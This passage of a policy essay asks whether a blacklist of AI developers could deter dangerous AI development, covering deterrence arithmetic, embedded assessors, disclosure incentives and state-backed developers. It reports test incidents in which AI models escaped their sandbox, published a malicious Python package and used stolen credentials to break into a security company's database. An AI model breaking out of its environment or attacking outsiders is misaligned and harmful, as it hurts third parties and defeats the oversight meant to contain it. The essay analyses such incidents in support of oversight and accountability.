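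The blacklist tells readers more than a voluntary code's list of signatories because the regulator has investigated, but investigating takes time and may lead to a lawsuit like Anthropic's. A voluntary code is cheaper to run and accuses nobody, although Bertuzzi reported that the US administration still accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Absence from a compulsory registry would tell readers more than absence from a voluntary code. If a powerful model were missing from the registry, either it would fall below the threshold or its developer would be breaking the law, and a business customer could ask which before buying.

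## Whether a list could deter dangerous AI development or deployment

The case for a safety blacklist of AI developers rests on an argument with five premises:

1. Outsiders can see dangerous conduct in time to act.
2. The people who read the list believe the listing body.
3. Someone with leverage over the developer, such as a cloud company, acts on the listing.
4. The developer expects to lose more from being listed than it would gain by going ahead.
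5. The activity cannot simply move elsewhere.

If all five hold, a self-interested developer will avoid the conduct. They are easier to defend for deployment (releasing a model to customers or the public) than for development (which includes training a model, testing it and using it inside the company).

### The deterrence condition

A list deters a developer if

probability of listing × loss if listed > gain from going ahead.

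Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer earns $20 billion a year and could gain $2 billion by skipping some safety tests and releasing a model three months early. If outsiders have a 60 per cent chance of finding out, and the listing body then has a 50 per cent chance of listing the company, the probability of listing is 30 per cent.

In the mildest case, only cautious customers (banks, hospitals and public agencies) react. They bring in $3 billion of the developer's revenue, and a third of that business leaves for a year. In a harsher case, cloud companies stop renting chips to the developer, and it loses half its revenue for a year because it cannot run its models for customers. The last column of the table is based on only an even chance that the cloud companies do this.

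| | Some customers leave | Computing supply stops | Computing supply may stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if listed | $1 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion on average |
| Probability of listing | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Expected loss | $0.3 billion | $3 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Gain from going ahead | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Deterred? | No | Yes | No |
| Probability needed to deter | Impossible | Over 20% | Over 40% |

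In the first column, better detection would not make the list a deterrent, because the developer would go ahead even if it were certain to be listed. A fine might not deter it either. Under its AI Act, the EU can fine developers up to 3 per cent of yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*), which for this developer would be up to $600 million.

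The calculation assumes that a careful developer is never listed. If the listing body's mistakes give a developer that runs every test a 10 per cent chance of being listed, skipping the tests raises that chance by only 20 percentage points. In the second column, the expected loss from skipping them then falls to $2 billion, equal to the gain. A rise in the chance of listing a careful developer therefore weakens the deterrent as much as an equal fall in the chance of listing a careless one.

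The gain is also likely to change as AI speeds up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. At double the pace, a three-month delay gives up as much progress as a six-month delay used to, so a penalty that deterred a developer last year may be too small now.

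### When every rival is on the list

A listed developer loses fewer customers if all its rivals are listed for the same fault, because customers must then stay or do without. If only a tenth of those who would have switched are willing to do without, the loss in the first column falls from $1 billion to $100 million. Rivals could easily end up on the list together, because developers tend to share faults. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July 2026 that their models had broken into outside organisations during tests, so a customer who left one for the other over this would have gained little.

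The harm from losing computing supply shrinks less when rivals are also blacklisted, because a developer without chips cannot serve anyone. But part of that harm comes from falling behind rivals, and that part disappears if they lose their chips too. A government would also hesitate to shut down its whole AI industry, and developers would know it.

A list that named every developer could still deter them in two ways. First, a developer that got off the list by correcting the fault would become the only unlisted supplier and could take customers from all the others. Developers might then race to be removed, provided that removal depended on each company's own conduct. Second, developers may gain less from going ahead if the list also holds back their rivals, because much of the reason for skipping tests is to beat those rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, have tied their safety pledges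 to what competitors do. The list would not have this second effect if every developer ignored it.

### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can examine a released model without the developer's help. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists three assessments of DeepSeek and Qwen models that METR made in 2025 without the companies' involvement. Skilled testers can miss a danger, but they can keep looking, and if they find one, a developer that runs the model on its own servers can withdraw it.

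Internal development is much harder to see, as Anthropic's break-ins show. They happened during cybersecurity tests that the company regularly runs before releasing a model. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left it connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

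In July Anthropic reported three such incidents, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. A fourth, from January, came to light only in August. Anthropic later explained that its first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed while gathering material to share with METR. A company with complete access therefore took about seven months to discover that its own model had attacked someone. A listing body that relied on public information would have had to wait for Anthropic to disclose the incident, unless a victim had noticed and complained.

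Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had kept writing that its targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that the models had been reckless. A listing body that acted on the July account would have recorded a badly configured test and missed a fault in the models. Waiting for the September account would have taken at least another month, while internal work continued.

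Some of the most capable models may never reach the public. Anthropic's August risk report describes an unreleased model that scored 62.8 per cent on a test of whether it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8 and 50.3 per cent for two Mythos models, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Such a report can be a month out of date when it appears. If the danger lies in models that help to build their successors, a listing body that waits for a public release will miss those that developers use only internally.

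The law has a similar gap. The AI Act exempts research, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that some lawyers think the exemption covers testing. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the break-ins could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's decision will affect what a European blacklist could cover.

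### Assessors inside the companies

One response to secrecy is to place outside assessors inside the companies. Until recently, outside testers mostly received an early version of a model shortly before its release, as in the tests OpenAI has arranged since GPT-4. An embedded assessor can also watch a model in training, follow decisions about how to use it, and talk to staff, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

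| Source of evidence | What it can reveal | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a released model | Behaviour of a model already in use | Testers' skill and, for hosted models, the developer's terms |
| Invited tests before release | Behaviour of one early version | The developer chooses the testers and the scope |
| Embedded assessors | Training, internal models, company decisions | The developer can redact reports or end a voluntary arrangement |
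| A regulator's requests and interviews | Whatever the law covers | Legal exemptions, too few staff |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever one employee saw | Fear of dismissal, confidentiality agreements |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the best-documented example. Six METR employees work in the company's offices using its equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto what they publish, but it can require some redactions.

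In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where they depended on evidence it could not show.

Confidential evidence would be awkward for a listing body, which has to give reasons. The listed developer could still defend itself, because the evidence comes from its own files, but customers and rival governments would have to trust the assessor without seeing the evidence. The assessor's word may be enough for a cloud company with a legal duty to act, but it is unlikely to persuade a customer who suspects a political motive.

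Access nevertheless improved what the public knew. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the report was just below two, and that it thought a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report could not have reached that judgement with any confidence.

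Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too small and too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company cannot revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The eleven-week assessment took about two and a half full-time-equivalent staff and included around fifteen interviews.

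METR has published findings that the companies that host it cannot have welcomed, though the charge that it is too close to them is serious. METR (2026) concluded in May that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise it. METR takes no payment for its assessments. By contrast, Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, though it concedes that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

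Gyges's argument about authority is stronger. Developers accept assessors partly because a critical report does them little harm. If the same report could lead to a listing that cost $10 billion, they would have good reason to admit fewer assessors, redact more or end the arrangement. A blacklist could therefore lose its best source of evidence unless the law guaranteed access, or the listing body treated withdrawing access as a reason for listing.

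### Belief and leverage

A listing body for AI would start without the reputation that FATF built over decades. If a government ran it, foreign developers would suspect protectionism, and if campaigners ran it, companies would dismiss it as they dismiss bad safety grades. Publishing its evidence and holding allies to the same standards as others would help it build credibility, though probably slowly.

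Whether companies believe a listing is justified matters less if the law requires them to act on it. A cloud company that faces a fine for serving a listed developer has a reason to stop even if it disagrees with the listing. But it will lobby against a listing that would lose it a major customer, and foreign governments may object too. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July 2026, The Next Web reported when the European Commission's powers over AI developers were about to take effect. A listing body may hesitate to list a company whose government can retaliate, which makes the developers that matter most less likely to be listed.

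Without a legal duty, customers seem unlikely to put pressure on developers. The break-ins harmed outsiders, and markets tend to penalise such harm only weakly. Anthropic's revenue kept growing quickly after it disclosed all four break-ins.

### The penalty on candour

A listing body that relies on companies' disclosures may punish the honest ones. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from a test, which prompted other companies to check their own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) followed nine days later and encouraged other developers to do similar reviews. A developer that declined would have had no findings to disclose, and so could have avoided being listed.

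Both companies then came under investigation in Europe. They gave documents to the AI Office, which enforces the Act for the Commission, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

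The evidence is mixed on whether Anthropic was penalised for its candour, though the sequence makes it look that way. An investigation is not a listing or a fine, and the Commission is asking about the break-ins, which would deserve investigation however they came to light. Anthropic also published its fuller and more damaging account after the AI Office had gained its powers on 2 August, so the risk of enforcement did not stop it from publishing. But it had already promised to update the July report, and a company that had made no such promise might not have published.

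Cooperation may have helped some developers for a while. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission left some developers, which it did not name, out of its first requests because it had already held close discussions with them. Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access* reports that the Commission had also praised OpenAI for offering access to its newest model, while Anthropic had made no similar offer. OpenAI still received a formal request later.

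A blacklist could give developers a strong financial reason to hide incidents. Suppose a developer finds an incident nobody else knows about. If it discloses the incident, the listing body will list it, at a cost of $1 billion. If it stays silent, there is a 10 per cent chance that the incident comes out anyway and the developer bears the same cost. Silence therefore costs $100 million on average, and a company that thinks only of money will say nothing. To make disclosure cheaper than silence, the listing body would have to raise the loss for discovered concealment above $10 billion or reduce the loss after disclosure to less than $100 million.

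Treating developers more lightly if they disclose incidents is probably more realistic. FATF gives countries an observation period before it names them, and a listing body could similarly give a developer that reports its own incident some months to correct the fault before listing it. A careless company could keep reporting incidents without improving, so a developer would have to lose this grace period if the same fault recurred.

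This still leaves developers with a reason not to search for incidents. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts, and each new search could have turned up something worse. A listing body would have to require such searches and list companies that failed to carry them out. Employees could also expose concealed incidents. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commission has launched a tool for whistleblowers and can interview staff during investigations, both of which make exposure more likely. If the chance of exposure rose from 10 to 50 per cent, the penalty for concealment would need to be only a little over twice the loss from disclosure.

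### Why the listing has to come before the harm

A FATF listing that follows a scandal can still improve what a country does next. But listing an AI developer after an irreversible harm, such as an epidemic started with a model's help or the loss of control over a system that copies itself, would be too late. A list could help prevent such harm only if the fear of being listed deterred developers beforehand, and that fear may be weak.

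A company cannot lose more than it has, so the threat of ruin may not deter it from risking much greater harm to others. Suppose that a developer worth $500 billion would gain $2 billion by going ahead, but believes that doing so carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that would ruin it. Its expected loss is $500 million, which is less than its gain. If the catastrophe would cost the world $100 trillion, the expected loss to everyone is $100 billion. The developer goes ahead because it would bear only a two-hundredth of the damage. If it is also overconfident and puts the chance at 1 in 100,000, the threat of ruin hardly affects its decision.

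A listing body would therefore need to list developers for acts it can observe before anyone is hurt, such as refusing an audit, blocking a test of a model, giving an assessor misleading answers, or passing a declared danger threshold without the promised safeguards. European law already allows fines for some of these acts. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing an information request or blocking a model evaluation "is finable on its own".

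If refusing an audit triggers listing, the probability of listing can be close to 100 per cent, because the listing body knows for certain when a company has refused. It also doesn't have to prove that a model is dangerous. The company gives up much less by accepting an audit than by forgoing a release. If hosting an audit costs $200 million in staff time and delay, even the weak list in the first column, with its loss of $1 billion, is enough to secure the audit, although it could not stop a release worth $2 billion. Country blacklists have similarly been better at obtaining laws and reviews than at obtaining changes in conduct that require large sacrifices.

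A danger threshold is a less certain trigger. METR and Anthropic looked at much the same evidence in 2026 and disagreed about whether a threshold had plausibly been crossed. A developer could litigate such a disagreement for years. Unless someone else set the thresholds, it could also raise them, as companies have rewritten their pledges to pause.

The main objection to early triggers is that they invite cosmetic compliance. A dangerous developer can welcome auditors, answer every question and carry on. Audits can also miss dangers. Anthropic's own audits before release, which nobody obstructed, gave no warning of how its models would behave in the break-ins. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, has stressed that assessors need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Early triggers make danger easier to find, but only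 a heavier penalty or a legal ban would then stop a release.

The listing body would also have to decide what counts as a refusal. If every redaction counted, Anthropic would have qualified for listing while it was giving METR more access than most developers give anyone. A fairer rule would let a company withhold facts from the public if it disclosed them to the listing body.

### A danger label as an advertisement

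Calling a model dangerous can make it sound powerful. Some money launderers may have used blacklists of countries to find places with lax controls, and criminals or foreign armies could use a list of dangerous models in the same way. Investors might read a listing as proof that a developer was ahead of its competitors. A government may also want a capable product from a supplier it has called a risk, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed.

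The wording of the list can reduce this problem. Listing a model as "able to break into a hardened network" may attract buyers, while most customers would rather avoid a company or product listed because it "refused an audit" or "attacked strangers during a test". When Anthropic recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident, the model committed a severely harmful act in roughly 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. A bank reading those figures would mainly conclude that Mythos 5 was the less reliable choice. A criminal might still want the model, so the published reasons would have to leave out details that help an attacker.

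### Where the activity could move

A frontier developer cannot easily move its data centres and staff abroad, but if the listing body penalised only unsafe releases, the developer could keep its strongest model for internal research and sell a weaker one. That would protect the public from misuse by customers, but the dangers of internal use would remain and become harder to see. A list that covers deployment alone could therefore make development less safe.

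A listing is also less of a deterrent to state-backed developers, because their governments can replace what they lose. If losing its computing supply costs a developer $10 billion and its government makes up $9 billion, the remaining loss is $1 billion. At a 30 per cent probability of listing, the expected loss is $300 million, which would not deter a developer that expected to gain more than that from the model. The government may also value the model for military reasons, which revenue figures leave out, and may treat a listing by a rival country as a hostile act. Zhipu kept raising money from Chinese investors, including state funds, after the United States listed it. A listing body that included the developer's own government would have more influence, but that government would have to agree to list companies it was funding.

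Outsiders can examine an openly released model more easily than an internal one, but its developer cannot recall it after publishing the weights. A listing can then discourage the developer's next release, but it cannot stop people from running copies of the current model. Cutting off the developer's computing supply doesn't help either, because users run the model themselves. Any deterrent therefore has to work before publication, when outsiders know least about the model.

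Open models also limit what a list of frontier developers can achieve. DeepSeek described its V4 model as three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. If a listing persuaded a leading company to hold back a dangerous ability, an openly released model might offer the same ability half a year later. The listing would then only delay the ability's spread, though the delay could still be valuable if software companies used it to fix weaknesses that the new model would exploit.

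### When the argument holds

A list could most plausibly deter a commercial developer from publicly releasing a model if the developer rents its computing power in countries that enforce the list. Those countries can reach the developer's customers and suppliers, and outsiders can test what it sells. Even then, the developer has to lose more from being listed than it gains from the release, which probably means that cloud companies must be legally required to cut it off. The listing body also has to list every developer that commits the same fault and remove each one as soon as it corrects the fault. Otherwise, listed companies would have little to gain by improving before their competitors do.

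To deter dangerous internal development, a list would also need assessors whose access does not depend on the company's goodwill, and a rule that treats a company more leniently for disclosing a problem than for concealing it. The acts that lead to listing would have to be ones that assessors can establish before any harm occurs. These conditions are not yet met. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded assessors may see or how they should report it, and how far European law applies to internal testing is disputed.

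The deterrence argument mostly fails for developers whose governments will cover their losses, and for models whose weights are already public. A list might still get a government-backed developer to accept an audit before its next release, if the audit cost little and the developer wanted foreign customers.
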